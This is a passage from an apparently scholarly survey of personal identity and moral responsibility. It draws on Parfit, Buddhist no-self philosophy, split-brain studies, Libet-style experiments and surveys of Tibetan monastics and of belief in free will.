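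But both buttons leave Hitler with the brain that planned the crimes. If the machine had instead used the random instructions to build a new man out of new matter in another country, he would feel the same remorse, but few people would want to put him on trial. A reductionist can therefore say that responsibility depends partly on physical links. Stone considers physical alternatives, but he tests them mainly by asking whether someone would accept pain now to spare the later patient torture. He assumes that whatever makes it reasonable to fear future pain also makes people responsible for past acts, but these may be two different relations.

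### Determinism is a separate problem

Owen's lawyer could offer two different philosophical defences. She could argue that Owen committed the robbery but could not have done otherwise, because his upbringing, brain and circumstances made it inevitable. Or she could argue that no person committed the robbery, or at least no person who is now in court.

Owen could say that the robbery was inevitable or that there is no person to blame, and an answer to one defence need not answer the other. If a random event in his brain had helped to cause the robbery, the robbery would not have been inevitable, but this would not show that Owen was a person. If he had an immaterial soul, there would be someone to blame, but the soul's choices might still have been inevitable. List's argument that people have alternatives at the psychological level likewise assumes that there is an agent who has them. If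 determinism excuses Owen, it excuses him as much an hour after the robbery as forty years later, whereas the excuse from fading connectedness grows stronger as he ages.

Parfit uses determinism only as an analogy. Some philosophers hold that people can deserve punishment even if their acts were causally inevitable, others deny it, and others think the question is unsettled. Parfit likewise thinks it is unsettled whether people can deserve punishment if personal identity involves no deep further fact.

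Coseru makes a similar separation in *Freedom from Responsibility*, which discusses Buddhism. He says that the Buddha was less concerned with determinism than with the fatalism of the Ājīvikas, an ancient Indian sect whose teacher Makkhali Gosāla held that human effort makes no difference to what happens. The Buddha pointed out that people who say this are making an effort. Coseru finds it harder to say whether anyone can be responsible on an account of action that mentions only impersonal causes, even if those causes do not make our acts inevitable.

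### The bearer of the burden

Both defences threaten retributive blame, the idea that wrongdoers deserve to suffer for what they did. They threaten forward-looking blame much less, because it aims to protect people, deter crimes or reform the criminal. If Owen is still violent, what he is like now is reason enough to lock him up. Deterrence, though, depends on whether young robbers care about what will happen to them at 64, and many may not.

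Parfit mentions a well-known drawback of forward-looking blame. If only the effects of punishment matter, it makes no difference whether Owen robbed the post office, provided that everyone believes he did. Defenders of forward-looking blame can answer that a system which knowingly punished innocent people would soon frighten everybody. This is a good reason not to set up such a system, but an innocent man in prison would have a different complaint, that he did nothing to deserve his punishment.

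Buddhists faced a similar problem in explaining karma, the process by which good and bad deeds later bring happiness and suffering. The Personalists quoted a scripture in which the Buddha calls the five aggregates a burden and the person its bearer. They argued that a burden can't carry itself, so the bearer must be something more than the aggregates.

Vasubandhu, who had already argued that a person separate from the aggregates would have no causal role, read the passage differently. He took the burden to be the earlier aggregates in a series, which cause suffering, and the bearer to be the later ones, which undergo it. On this reading, the young man's act burdens the old man with guilt, fear of arrest and perhaps a prison sentence, and no third thing passes from one to the other.

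This explains why the suffering arises in Owen's series and not in Joan's, but it doesn't show that the suffering is deserved. A hangover follows from last night's drinking in the same way, and nobody thinks the headache is a just punishment. On Vasubandhu's account, the drinker has a reason to stop sooner if he cares about the morning, but his neighbours have no reason to make his headache worse.

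Hidalgo accepts this result. His Buddhist Reductionist would punish a violent criminal only to prevent further suffering. As he describes them, Buddhist Reductionists also deny that anger and resentment are fitting responses in themselves, although either may sometimes do some good. He adds that they have plenty of room to question whether our present ways of blaming and punishing do good.

### A useful fiction or a dangerous one

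If nobody strictly deserves anything, we could keep talking about persons or try to stop. Siderits thinks "person" is a useful fiction worth keeping. To see what would go wrong without it, suppose a criminal named Owen says in court, "The man who did that was 24 and is gone. Why should I be locked up for him?" If he means it, prison will teach him nothing, because he will see it as bad luck rather than a result of what he did. And if he had thought of his future this way at 24, the threat of prison would not have restrained him.

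On this view, people suffer less overall when each series of aggregates learns to treat its past and future as its own, because they then save money, look after their teeth and take responsibility for the harm they have done. This fiction is worth keeping only where it reduces suffering, so it would not justify a long sentence for Owen at 64 if the sentence protected nobody and deterred nobody.

Chadha, who thinks the idea of a person is as dangerous as the idea of a self, could point out that it may also do harm here. Owen may have spent forty years dreading arrest, and Joan may have spent them hating him. Thinking of themselves and each other as lasting persons helps to sustain both feelings. In *Eliminating Selves and Persons* she argues that a Buddhist view without selves or persons would require us to reconsider responsibility, praise and blame, compensation and how we treat one another.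 She argues only that we should take this alternative seriously, not that we should make these changes.

Chadha's reading of Vasubandhu is controversial. A reviewer of her book on him argued that her main evidence, Vasubandhu's attack on the Personalists, is inconclusive. Someone can reject the Personalists' kind of person and still accept one who exists by convention, as Hanner thinks Vasubandhu did. The reviewer added that agency and responsibility would be easier to explain if Vasubandhu could appeal to such a person. He also disputed her claim that Buddhists don't recommend giving up special concern for oneself and loved ones, since the Buddhist writer Śāntideva recommends doing so.

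Who is right about the word "person" depends partly on whether human beings can keep the prudence and reliability that come with thinking of themselves as persons while losing the dread and hatred, so the textual question doesn't settle it. Someone might manage this after years of meditation, but a society would also have to consider people who stopped caring about their future without becoming any kinder.

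### Different concerns may follow different relations

The American philosopher David Shoemaker argues that the practical concerns people associate with personal identity are of several kinds, and that different relations may ground them. He therefore rejects our assumption so far that one relation, whether identity or connectedness, must support all our practices. Variations on Owen's story illustrate his view.

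Suppose Owen has severe dementia when the police arrive. He has forgotten the robbery and can't understand the charge. Blaming him now seems pointless, because he has lost the psychological features we respond to when we blame someone. But he still owns his house, his daughter still visits him as her father, and the nurse still gives him the pills with his name on them. Ownership, family ties and medical care seem to follow the living body.

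Joan is now 70, and her wrist never healed properly. If connectedness determined compensation as well as guilt, her claim would have shrunk at the same rate as Owen's guilt, which is hard to believe. Even if an illness had erased her memory of the robbery, we would still think she should be compensated, because she is the one whose wrist hurts.

Anticipation may depend on a third relation. If Owen, who is in the early stages of dementia, learned that he would need a painful operation in five years, he could reasonably dread the pain, even if he expected to remember almost nothing of his present life by then. Perhaps he would dread it because the same brain will feel the pain. It would not follow that he will then be answerable for what he does today.

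Allowing different practices to depend on different relations gives reductionists a reply to Stone, who defines "what matters in survival" as whatever carries responsibility and also makes it rational to anticipate future experiences. If no single relation does both, his failure to find one doesn't show that nothing matters. This approach also makes the moderate claim more flexible, since desert can fade over forty years while compensation does not. The disadvantage is that we must work out the relevant relation for each practice, and our intuitions about unusual cases may conflict.

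Anyone who believes in persons can accept that ownership, blame and compensation could depend on different facts about the same person. But an eliminativist denies that these facts all belong to a single thing. On this view, the word "Owen" groups together several relations that usually occur together, and dementia separates them.

### Promises

The same issue arises for both the maker and the recipient of a promise. Parfit thinks it plausible that a promise binds its maker less as connectedness fades. The recipient can avoid the corresponding problem by asking for a promise to "you, and all of your later selves". It is less clear that the maker can do the same, since one can object that people can commit only themselves, not their later selves.

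Parfit imagines a young Russian socialist in the nineteenth century who will inherit vast estates and intends to give the land to the peasants. Fearing that his ideals will fade, he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise never to consent, even if he begs her to. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In middle age he asks her to revoke the document and tells her that she is free of her promise.

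We usually think that anyone of sound mind can release others from promises made to them. But the wife may feel that she made the promise to the young man she loved, and that this cynical landowner has no right to release her, just as nobody can release her from a promise to someone who has died. Parfit finds this understandable. The case can also be read without successive selves, since the young man asked for the promise so that his older self couldn't change the plan. Either way, the middle-aged husband also has a complaint, because she is giving away his land.

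The comparison with nations doesn't support the idea that promises weaken with time. Governments repay bonds even when everyone who decided to issue them is dead. Lenders rely on this, and few would make a long loan to a country whose obligation to repay weakened as its citizens changed. If persons are like nations, Owen's promise at 24 to repay his brother could still be fully binding when he is 64, because his brother has relied on it.

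An eliminativist can use the same reason. Joint undertakings would fail if people stopped keeping their word, and the resulting disappointment would be real whether or not it belonged to a person. Buddhist monks and nuns have long taken vows and held one another to them, while teaching that nobody has a lasting self. But this is only a general reason to keep promises. If Owen could do slightly more good by giving the money to a stranger, it is harder to explain why he should give it to his brother. Stone concedes that rights, contracts and special duties to family are hard to defend if there are no persons. He thinks utilitarianism survives, because it requires only that pleasant mental states are better than painful ones.

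The table compares what is left on three views. The last column is an inference from Chadha's position, not a list of reforms she proposes.

| Practice | Moderate claim | "Person" as a useful fiction | No persons, even as a fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection | Justified by what the offender is like now | Justified in the same way | Justified in the same way |
| Deterrence | Works if offenders feel connected to their future | Works because people take their future to be their own | Needs some other reason to care about later suffering |
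| Resentment | Can be fitting, perhaps less so as connections fade | Justified only if it does some good | Something to outgrow |
| Desert | Comes in degrees | Spoken of, but not strictly real | None |
| Compensation | Owed to the injured person | A useful rule for repairing harm | Help for whatever suffering remains |
| Promises | Binding, perhaps less so with time | Binding by a useful convention | Kept for the sake of their effects |

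### Whether moral thought still has an effect

Coseru worries that moral language has no real function on views like those in the last two columns. If we describe actions only as impersonal events causing one another, he thinks we may end up with "moral epiphenomenalism", the view that moral thought is a by-product that explains nothing. Ethical conduct would then be no different from conduct that merely gets useful results.

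Suppose Owen writes to Joan to apologise because he has come to see that he wronged her. An impersonal account can include this change of mind. Without it he would not have written the letter, so it made a difference in the sense that Woodward and List use. Coseru is right that something else may be missing. Owen believes he has a reason to apologise even if it does no good, and it is not obvious what that reason could be if an apology is valuable only for its effects.

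Coseru also doubts that pain can exist without someone who feels it. He argues that pain exists only as a particular burning or stinging for someone, and that "generic pain" makes no sense. This matters to Hidalgo and Stone, who both appeal to the badness of suffering that belongs to no one. Stone replies that an experience can occur from a point of view without a further thing that has the point of view. He says that if we take the bat out of a bat's stream of experience, the point of view remains. So the eliminativist can accept that every pain has its own particular feel, and deny only that it has an owner.

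Coseru also criticizes the ideal of the *bodhisattva*, who in Mahāyāna Buddhism works to end the suffering of all beings. Śāntideva allows advanced bodhisattvas to break moral rules out of compassion. They also feel no resentment, because they see nobody to resent. Coseru thinks this frees them from responsibility but has an unacceptable result, since someone who can't be responsible can't act as an agent either. However, Karin Meyers, a scholar of Buddhism, notes that some Buddhists find an impersonal view of action therapeutic and think it gives them more control. If Owen regarded his temper as an event with causes, he might learn to notice it before he hit anyone.

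### Whether anyone is owed anything

Fletcher (2023) raises a related objection to Siderits in *Buddhist No-Self Reductionism, Moral Address, and the Metaphysics of Moral Practice*. He relies on the philosopher Stephen Darwall's idea of a second-personal reason, which depends on one person's authority to make a claim on another. If you are standing on my foot, you have a reason to move because pain is bad wherever it occurs. You also have a second-personal reason to move, because it is *my* foot and I am entitled to tell you to get off. Resentment, guilt and apology all seem to involve second-personal reasons.

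According to Fletcher, one must sincerely believe in persons to act on a second-personal reason. So a Buddhist who has accepted that there are strictly no persons may find it useful to think of Joan as a person, but can't sincerely intend anything towards her as one. Fletcher gives schematic sentences such as "__ resents __ for the suffering __ has caused __", and doubts that they describe a moral relation at all when the blanks are filled with momentary mental and physical events.

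He concludes only that these Buddhists can't fully take part in a morality based on mutual claims. He allows that they can have other kinds of moral intentions, since people can also care about animals, works of art and the natural environment. He adds that they should avoid theories in which persons and their relationships are central, such as virtue ethics and the ethics of care.

Fletcher grants that his argument may fail if Siderits can keep conventional and ultimate truth apart. In that case, the Buddhist's ordinary belief in Joan isn't simply false. Similarly, a shopkeeper who knows that banknotes have value only by convention can still sincerely acknowledge a debt of fifty pounds to a supplier. The comparison is limited, though, because the convention about money needs people who accept it, and the convention about persons was supposed to explain people.

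Reductionists don't face this problem, since they think Joan exists and can make claims on Owen. Chadha could accept much of what Fletcher says and reply that people are better off without the habit of demanding things from one another. Stone appeals to compassion. If a friend wrongly believes he is the victim of a conspiracy, a compassionate person enters into his fear without sharing his belief. Similarly, someone who knows there are no persons can be moved by how things seem to those who think there are. This gives us a reason to comfort Joan. But Joan thinks Owen owes her an apology, and we can sympathise with a paranoid friend without thinking his imaginary persecutors owe him one.

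## Experiments and clinical findings on whether one self is in control

Owen's case raised the question of how closely the gardener is linked to the robber. But at any moment there seemed to be just one Owen, who controlled his own hands and could say what he was doing. Some findings in neuroscience and psychology cast doubt on this too. They may count against three different claims: that something inside a human being controls that human being's actions, that people know why they act as they do, and that there are persons at all.

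### Cutting the link between the hemispheres

The corpus callosum, a band of more than 200 million nerve fibres, connects the brain's two cerebral hemispheres. In severe epilepsy, seizures can spread along these fibres, so surgeons have occasionally cut them. People disagreed about how this would affect the mind long before surgeons did it. Schechter (2018), in *Self-Consciousness and “Split” Brains*, recounts that the nineteenth-century psychologist Gustav Fechner expected the cut to produce two selves, just as cutting a worm in half produces two worms. The British psychologist William McDougall expected one self to remain, and offered his own brain for the test if he ever became incurably ill.

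The first operations, around 1940, seemed to change the patients very little. The effects became clear in the 1960s, when Roger Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga at Caltech found ways to give information to one hemisphere at a time. The right hemisphere receives what a person sees to the left of centre and feels with the left hand, while the left hemisphere receives the same from the right side and usually controls speech. A patient who holds a comb in the left hand with their eyes closed therefore can't name it. But if asked to use it, the patient combs their hair with that hand, as Fernandez (2025) describes in *New findings in split-brain science*.

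In *Forebrain Commissurotomy and Conscious Awareness*, Sperry (1977) reported that split-brain patients sometimes shook their heads in disgust at their own spoken answers, apparently because the right hemisphere knew the answers were wrong. He concluded that the operation produces "two conscious minds or selves". He admitted that he had inferred the right hemisphere's experiences almost entirely from patients' nonverbal behavior, and that emotions passed quickly from one hemisphere to the other. *Phenomenal disunities in the split brain* quotes the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who wrote in 1971 that the idea of a single person was "in difficulties".

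The same behaviour often allows more than one interpretation. Researchers showed a digit to the right hemisphere of a patient known as Joe. He guessed aloud while his left hand pointed up or down until he got it right. Although this looks like two people playing a guessing game, de Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Split-Brain* that Joe may have known the answer all along and found it hard to put into words.

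### Whether patients respond as one agent

Yair Pinto and colleagues challenged the classic account in *Split brain* (2017), a study of two patients after surgeons had completely cut their corpus callosum. The patients could not compare things on the left of their view with things on the right. But they could report that something had appeared anywhere in view, and they did much better than chance at saying where and what it was. It made no difference whether they answered with the left hand, the right hand or in words, even when they were very confident. The researchers concluded that the surgery divides perception without creating two conscious perceivers.

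Volz, Hillyard and colleagues (2018), in *Unifying control over the body*, replied that two conscious hemispheres could produce the same results. Each hemisphere can control either arm for simple pointing, and deeper parts of the brain that surgeons leave intact may pass rough information about location between them. The hemispheres can also learn to cue each other with tiny movements of the eyes or face. One patient could name numbers from 2 to 9 that only his right hemisphere had seen, but he took longer with larger numbers. He explained that he counted silently until a number "stood out".

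Apparent cooperation between the hemispheres can also be misleading. When another patient saw "bow" with one hemisphere and "arrow" with the other, his left hand drew a bow and arrow, as if he had combined the words. But when the words were "hot" and "dog", it drew a fire and then a dog, never a hot dog.

Pinto, Villa and colleagues (2023), in *Visual integration across fixation*, still maintain that conscious processes remain unified in split-brain patients. In their 2020 review, de Haan and colleagues, who include researchers from both camps, agreed that the evidence could not settle whether such a patient has one conscious agent or two. They suggested asking patients to choose repeatedly among four options by imagining a different thing for each, while a scanner reads each hemisphere's choice separately. If two agents chose independently and at random, their choices would match ten times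 in a row only about once in a million attempts. Matching choices would be less informative than differing ones, though, because two agents that shared a lifetime of memories might also share tastes.

Schechter and Bayne (2021), in *Consciousness after split-brain surgery*, distinguish being a single agent from having a unified experience. They argue it is unclear whether D.D.C., one of Pinto's patients, is unified in either sense. Even if one agent controls his hands and voice, this would not show that everything he sees belongs to one experience.

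### A remaining centimetre

Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025), in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, tested four more patients between six months and about seven years after surgery. The cut was complete in three of them, but in the fourth, BT, the surgeon had stopped about a centimetre short because an artery made it dangerous to continue. In one test, the experimenter touched a finger that the patient could not see, and the patient had to indicate the same place on that hand or the other one.

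| Patient | Correct with the same hand | Correct with the other hand |
|---|---|---|
| BT, about 1 cm left uncut | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| TJ, complete cut | 26 of 26 | 4 of 30 |
| NR, complete cut | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| LJ, complete cut | 3 of 4 | 0 of 3 |

When TJ held an object in her left hand, she insisted that she felt nothing there, although she had located every touch. Her right hand could not arrange coloured blocks into patterns, and she blamed her eyesight. Her left hand then made most of the patterns quickly.

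Bekir and colleagues found no sign of the unified responses that Pinto had reported. TJ's 30 trials are good evidence that touch information did not cross between her hands, but some of the other results are weak. NR named three of five objects in his left hand, and the researchers count this as no better than chance only because someone guessing with a one-in-five chance each time would do at least as well about 6 percent of the time. The visual test used only spoken answers, so it did not repeat Pinto's comparison between hands and speech.

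BT's results are more surprising. His remaining fibres lie at the back of the corpus callosum, which researchers associate with vision, so they expected him to fail the tests of touch, but he passed every test. In *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, Santander, Bekir and colleagues also found widespread connections between the activity of the two hemispheres in patients with partial cuts. Sperry had noted in 1977 that a one-centimetre strand was enough in animals. Nobody knows whether BT's brain reorganised itself in the six years after surgery or whether he never had the usual symptoms.

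If a centimetre of fibres can make the difference, there are probably intermediate cases with fewer fibres, in which the hemispheres share some information but not enough for full unity. Godfrey-Smith, reviewing Schechter's *Self-Consciousness and 'Split' Brains*, discusses the possibility that unity is partial. A feeling of dread might be experienced together with what each hemisphere sees, although the two sights are not experienced together. If so, there may be no whole number of minds in that head, and "One or two?" would be an empty question, as Parfit thought "Which one is he?" was.

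### Two thinkers in one person

Schechter thinks a split-brain patient contains two thinkers but is one person. Some patients' left hands have tried to write answers on the back of the right hand, until the experimenter told them to stop. Godfrey-Smith thinks this is good evidence that there are sometimes two minds, because writing on the back of the other hand rather than on the table is a sensible way to get a message across.

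Schechter's case for one person depends on how people tell themselves apart from others. You can feel from the inside and directly move only your own body. The two hemispheres share one body, so neither can use this difference to tell itself apart from the other. In a summary of *Self-Consciousness and "Split" Brains*, she explains that the speaking hemisphere may ask "Why did I do that?" about something the other one did, but it never says "She did it." Neither can be embarrassed in front of the other. She concludes that the two thinkers together make up one person, because being a person involves being able to think of oneself as someone others can judge.

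One could object that two people can fail to recognise each other and still be two people, as when two prisoners each mistake the other's tapping for noisy pipes. The prisoners could discover their mistake and begin a conversation, though, whereas Schechter thinks the two hemispheres could recognise each other only by theoretical reasoning. Her argument therefore depends on whether personhood requires the ordinary, immediate ability to tell oneself from others. It also shows that we can't find out how many persons there are just by counting thinkers.

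Binns (1994) argues in *Affect, Agency, and Engagement* that the operation divides some functions of perception and control but not the person. He notes that surgeons leave the lower parts of the brain intact, including areas involved in emotion and motivation. He adds that persons are partly social. The law holds an individual responsible for past acts, just as it treats a company as the same debtor after its staff have changed. This explains why a court would treat TJ as one defendant, but a court could do that even if she had two minds.

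### Explaining a choice one did not make

In another classic experiment, a patient's left hemisphere saw a chicken's claw and his right hemisphere saw a snowy scene. His right hand pointed to a picture of a chicken, and his left hand to a picture of a shovel. Asked why, he said that the chicken went with the claw and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. His left hemisphere, which controlled his speech, had not seen the snow, so he sincerely gave a plausible reason based on what it had seen.

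People with undivided brains do something similar. In 2005 the Swedish psychologists Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face they found more attractive. Sometimes the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed the switch immediately in only about 13 percent of these cases, or about a quarter when the researchers included suspicions that came out later. One man explained his choice by saying he liked earrings, although the woman he had chosen wore none. The researchers called this "choice blindness".

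The result is evidence against accurate self-knowledge, but it doesn't show that no one made the choice, since the experimenter could swap the photographs only because each participant had already picked one. In 2013 Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment, but for some choices an interviewer first helped people recall in detail how they had chosen. With this help, people detected the swap 80 percent of the time, so they may have access to more of their reasons than they normally use. The choices were also unimportant, and most people would notice a swap in an important one, such as their choice of house.

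### When a decision begins

Even if Ruth accepts that she is sometimes wrong about her reasons, she might still think her movements begin when she consciously decides to move. In 1983 the American physiologist Benjamin Libet and colleagues tested this with five subjects, who flexed their fingers or wrist whenever they felt like it while watching a spot circle a clock face every 2.56 seconds. Afterwards they said where the spot had been when they first felt the urge to move. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential, a slow build-up of electrical activity before voluntary movements. For spontaneous movements, this build-up began about 550 milliseconds before the movement, but the reported urge came about 200 milliseconds before it. The brain seemed to start about 350 milliseconds before the person wanted to move.

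Libet had to average the readiness potential over about 40 movements to see it clearly. In 2012 Aaron Schurger, Jacobo Sitt and Stanislas Dehaene argued that the averaging may create the apparent early start. On their model, brain activity drifts up and down at random, and someone who has no reason to move at any particular moment moves when it crosses a threshold. Suppose a man sells shares whenever their price first reaches £10. If we line up the price charts for many such sales and average them, the price will appear to climb steadily towards each sale, although he decided nothing during the climb. Similarly, the early part of the readiness potential may not be an unconscious decision to move.

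The model removes a reason to think that the brain decides first, but it doesn't show that the conscious urge causes the movement. We also can't learn much from these experiments about choices that people deliberate over. In 2019 Uri Maoz and colleagues asked people to choose between charities that might receive $1,000. They found a readiness potential when the choice made no difference to the outcome, but not when it did.

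Even Libet's own interpretation counts only against a conscious controller that starts actions from nothing. If Ruth is a whole human being, the activity in her brain before she notices an urge is as much a part of her as the urge.

### Losing the sense of self

People who take LSD or psilocybin sometimes report "ego dissolution", in which their sense of being an "I" separate from the world fades or disappears. In 2016 Robin Carhart-Harris and colleagues reported a study in which 20 volunteers received LSD on one day and a placebo on another. Volunteers whose brain scans showed a greater loss of communication between two areas associated with memory tended to report more ego dissolution. The evidence is limited because people can usually tell when they have taken LSD, and they must rate from memory an experience that may have disrupted memory.

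In *Self unbound* (2017), the philosophers Chris Letheby and Philip Gerrans argue that the brain represents a simple, lasting self because this helps it combine information, and that psychedelics disrupt this representation. They conclude that the representation is useful but false, and that no self exists.

The drug experiences support the first half of this conclusion better than the second. A drug that stopped people from seeing trees would reveal something about vision, but it would not show that there are no trees. To show that the representation is false, Letheby and Gerrans need the further claim that nothing in us is simple and unchanging. Even if they are right, it follows only that there is no simple, unchanging self. The volunteer who lost her sense of self still has a body in the scanner and can describe the experience the next day.

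### Agency without accurate self-knowledge

In *Talking to Our Selves* (2015), the American philosopher John Doris uses findings like choice blindness to raise a more direct problem about action. Many philosophers think that people act as agents when they reflect accurately on what to do and act on that reflection. But some behaviour has causes that people would not accept as reasons if they knew about them, which Doris calls "defeaters". In a study by Melissa Bateson and colleagues, people using a university coffee room paid almost three times as much for their drinks when a picture of eyes hung above the price list as when a picture of flowers did. Nobody would give the picture as their reason for paying. If we can rarely rule out such influences, it seems we are rarely justified in saying that someone acted as an agent.

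Later analyses that pooled many experiments found no reliable effect of pictures of eyes on generosity. Doris's argument depends on how common and powerful such influences are, not on this one example. If a picture only makes it slightly more likely that someone will pay for milk, the person may still have paid mainly because it was fair. Requiring us to rule out every defeater may also be too strict, since we trust our eyes without ruling out every illusion.

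Doris still thinks people can be agents. In his view, they act as agents when their behaviour expresses their values, even if they don't know exactly why they act, and other people help them to act this way. Suppose Ruth tells her sister that she gets up early because she values being punctual, when in fact a noisy boiler wakes her. Her sister then teases her whenever she is late, and Ruth begins to make an effort to be on time. Her explanation was wrong when she gave it, but giving it helped her to become punctual.

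Similarly, in later choice blindness experiments, people who had accepted the wrong face tended to prefer it when they chose again. This supports Doris's claim that our explanations shape what we do next, but it also raises a difficulty for him, because the new preference came from the experimenter's trick. Social exchange can give people values as well as help them express their own. To tell these apart, we would have to ask whether Ruth would still value punctuality if she learned about the boiler.

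### From no controller to no person

In 1969, Dennett distinguished the personal level, where a person wants to save her tooth, from the subpersonal level, where cells in her eyes respond to changes in light. Many philosophers have since treated questions about the personal level as answerable without studying the processes below it. Rupert argues in *Naturalism Meets the Personal Level* that there is no separate personal level.

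He thinks the job of cognitive science is to explain measured behaviour, such as how quickly and accurately people respond. The models that do this best mix conscious memories and beliefs with unconscious processes, and their success doesn't depend on sorting these causes into two levels. Differences between the causes don't create levels either, just as differences between gases and solids don't give nature a gaseous level and a solid level.

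This could be a problem for List, who placed Ruth's alternatives at a psychological level that leaves out the ions in her brain. If the best models combine her beliefs with unconscious processes, there may be no purely psychological state from which she could either get up or stay in bed. List could reply that a mixed model would still leave out individual ions, so her possible histories might still branch.

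Rupert stresses that giving up the personal level doesn't mean giving up the self, consciousness or beliefs, which may all appear in the best models. His argument therefore supports eliminativism less than its language suggests. But it also blocks the easy reply that experimenters count the people they test. Bekir and colleagues counted four patients, not seven, but Rupert would say this shows only that they could tell four bodies apart.

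To conclude that there are no persons because nothing in the brain is in overall command, one must assume that a person needs a central controller. France exists even though nobody directs everything it does, and a reductionist has no reason to think persons are different.

A weaker and more plausible premise is that the processes in one body must work together well enough for the whole to carry out plans and answer for what it does. Experiments could show that this condition fails. Split-brain patients sometimes come close to failing it in the laboratory, but not in everyday life. De Haan and colleagues report that the patients behave normally in company and say they feel unchanged. If TJ's left hand learned to write letters in which "I" never meant the woman who speaks, and made promises that she refused to keep, that would be a reason to think that two persons were there, but not that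 there were none.

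## Surveys and court cases on identity and blame

Parfit wrote that when he stopped believing in a deep further fact about his identity, he cared less about the rest of his own life and more about other people. Buddhists have long promised something similar to anyone who sees that there is no lasting self. Both claims are about how a belief affects the people who hold it, so surveys and experiments can test them.

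### Monks and nuns who deny the self

*Death and the Self* (Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues, 2018) compared Tibetan Buddhists from monasteries in India with lay Tibetans, Bhutanese Buddhists, Hindus from around Varanasi, and Americans who were Christian or had no religion. The study also asked 30 Buddhist scholars to answer some of the questions as a good Buddhist should.

They first asked 520 people how closely they expected to resemble their present selves in a week, a year and five years, from 0 (completely different) to 100 (exactly the same). The question mentioned personality, values and ambitions, so it measured roughly what Parfit called connectedness. Over the three periods, the Americans averaged 78.7 and the monks and nuns 6.1. For five years ahead, all 60 monks and nuns answered zero. On a checklist of reasons not to fear death, 95 percent of the monks and nuns ticked that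 no self stays the same anyway.

Larger groups then answered questions about dying. Nearly 1,600 people rated 31 reasons for fearing death in a year's time, four of them about the destruction of the self or personality. Almost 1,200 imagined having a disease that would kill them in six months. They could take the only dose of a medicine and live six months longer, or let it go to a stranger with the same disease. The extra life it would give the stranger varied from a month or less to more than five years.

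| Group | Belief in an unchanging core self (1–7) | Fear of the self's destruction (1–7) | Would keep the medicine even if the stranger gained over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tibetan monks and nuns | 1.71 | 5.74 | 72% |
| Lay Tibetans | 3.11 | 3.04 | not asked |
| Bhutanese | 2.99 | 3.63 | not asked |
| Hindus | 5.38 | 3.27 | 34% |
| Americans | 5.45 | 3.11 (Christian), 3.33 (no religion) | 26% (Christian), 31% (no religion) |
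| Scholars' ideal Buddhist | 1.53 | 2.23 | not asked |

The monks and nuns were the most afraid of losing the self and the least willing to give up the medicine, although the researchers had predicted that they would be the least afraid and the least attached to their own lives. But their total scores on the fear questionnaire were about the same as those of most other groups.

The scale may also have confused people. On the fear questionnaire, 1 meant "totally correct" and 7 meant "totally incorrect", the reverse of the scale for the questions about a core self, and the researchers reversed the answers afterwards. If the monks and nuns took 7 to mean agreement, their true average would be 2.26, almost exactly what the scholars recommended. Nothing in the study shows that this happened, and the answers to the medicine question, which had no such scale, also suggest strong concern for themselves.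 But it would be easy to repeat the test with the scale reversed.

The medicine question also has problems. A monk might think his life does more good than a stranger's, and nobody had to give up any medicine.

Nichols and colleagues think that the monks and nuns sincerely deny the self but still feel like one. If you remember your first kiss, it seems that you were there, however much you have changed since. Milarepa, one of Tibet's most revered Buddhists, describes in his life story how grief overwhelmed him when he found his mother's bones, and he writes about it as something that happened to him. Buddhist philosophers distinguish two kinds of belief in the self. One comes from doctrine and can be removed by argument, while the other is inborn and yields only to long meditation. None of the people in the study were long-term meditators.

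The researchers add that doctrine may remove the expectation of surviving death more easily than the sense of continuing through life. Death would then seem to the monks and nuns like the end of the only self they feel they have. But they believed in an afterlife as firmly as the other groups did, so on this explanation they would have to expect a next life without feeling that it would be theirs.

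The survey can't separate the effect of the doctrine from the effects of the rest of monastic life, and its questions were about selves and character, not about whether persons exist. It is still good evidence that someone can deny the self for years without becoming braver or more generous.

### Weakening the belief in free will

A better way to find out what a belief causes is to change it in some people and not in others, as psychologists have done with belief in free will. Someone can doubt free will without doubting that persons exist, but either doubt gives a reason to question blame.

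In 2008 Kathleen Vohs and Jonathan Schooler gave some students a passage in which Francis Crick argues against free will, and gave others a passage from the same book that didn't mention it. All of them then did mental arithmetic on a computer. The experimenters told them that a fault would make the answers appear unless they pressed a key. Those who had read the argument against free will let more answers appear. In a second experiment, students who had read statements against free will paid themselves more for a test they marked themselves.

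Other laboratories soon linked weaker belief in free will to aggression, prejudice and unhelpfulness, and to milder punishment. But several attempts to repeat the main results failed.

*Manipulating Belief in Free Will and Its Downstream Consequences* (Genschow, Cracco and colleagues, 2022) combined 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished. Reading or watching material against free will weakened belief in it by an average of 0.29 standard deviations. This is a small shift, since the average participant who saw the material still believed in free will more strongly than about 39 percent of those who did not see it. The material also weakened belief in dualism, the view that people have souls distinct from their bodies, so it probably affected what people thought about selves as well as choices.

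The researchers found no good evidence that any of this changed behaviour. In 23 experiments on antisocial behaviour and attitudes, the average effect was 0.33 standard deviations, but small studies tended to find large effects and large studies none. This pattern suggests that some small studies went unpublished because they found nothing. Two standard corrections for this each reduced the effect to zero. The researchers found no reliable effect on cheating, conformity or punishment either. Failure to change people's beliefs doesn't explain these results, because studies that had confirmed a change in belief found, if anything, slightly less effect on antisocial behaviour than the others.

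The meta-analysis covers studies collected up to August 2019. A newer experiment, *The impact of free will beliefs on implicit learning* (2022), also weakened participants' belief in free will but found no detectable change in how well they picked up hidden patterns.

Some philosophers have feared that people would behave badly if they stopped believing in free will, and others have hoped that they would become less vindictive. Experiments that try to weaken this belief support neither prediction, but they are a weak test of both. Participants spend only minutes reading or watching the material, and its effect on belief was 0.38 standard deviations when researchers measured it immediately and 0.21 after participants had done another task. Someone who had given up the belief permanently might behave differently.

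### Living without an inner chooser

In *Living without free will*, the British psychologist Blackmore (2013) describes her own attempt to live that way. When she interviewed leading philosophers and neuroscientists about consciousness, she was amazed by how many thought free will was an illusion but lived as if they had it. The psychologist Daniel Wegner, known for his research on the feeling of control, thought that almost everyone who is happy and healthy lives this way. The philosopher Patricia Churchland called the illusion useful. Crick and a few others simply accepted that they had no free will.

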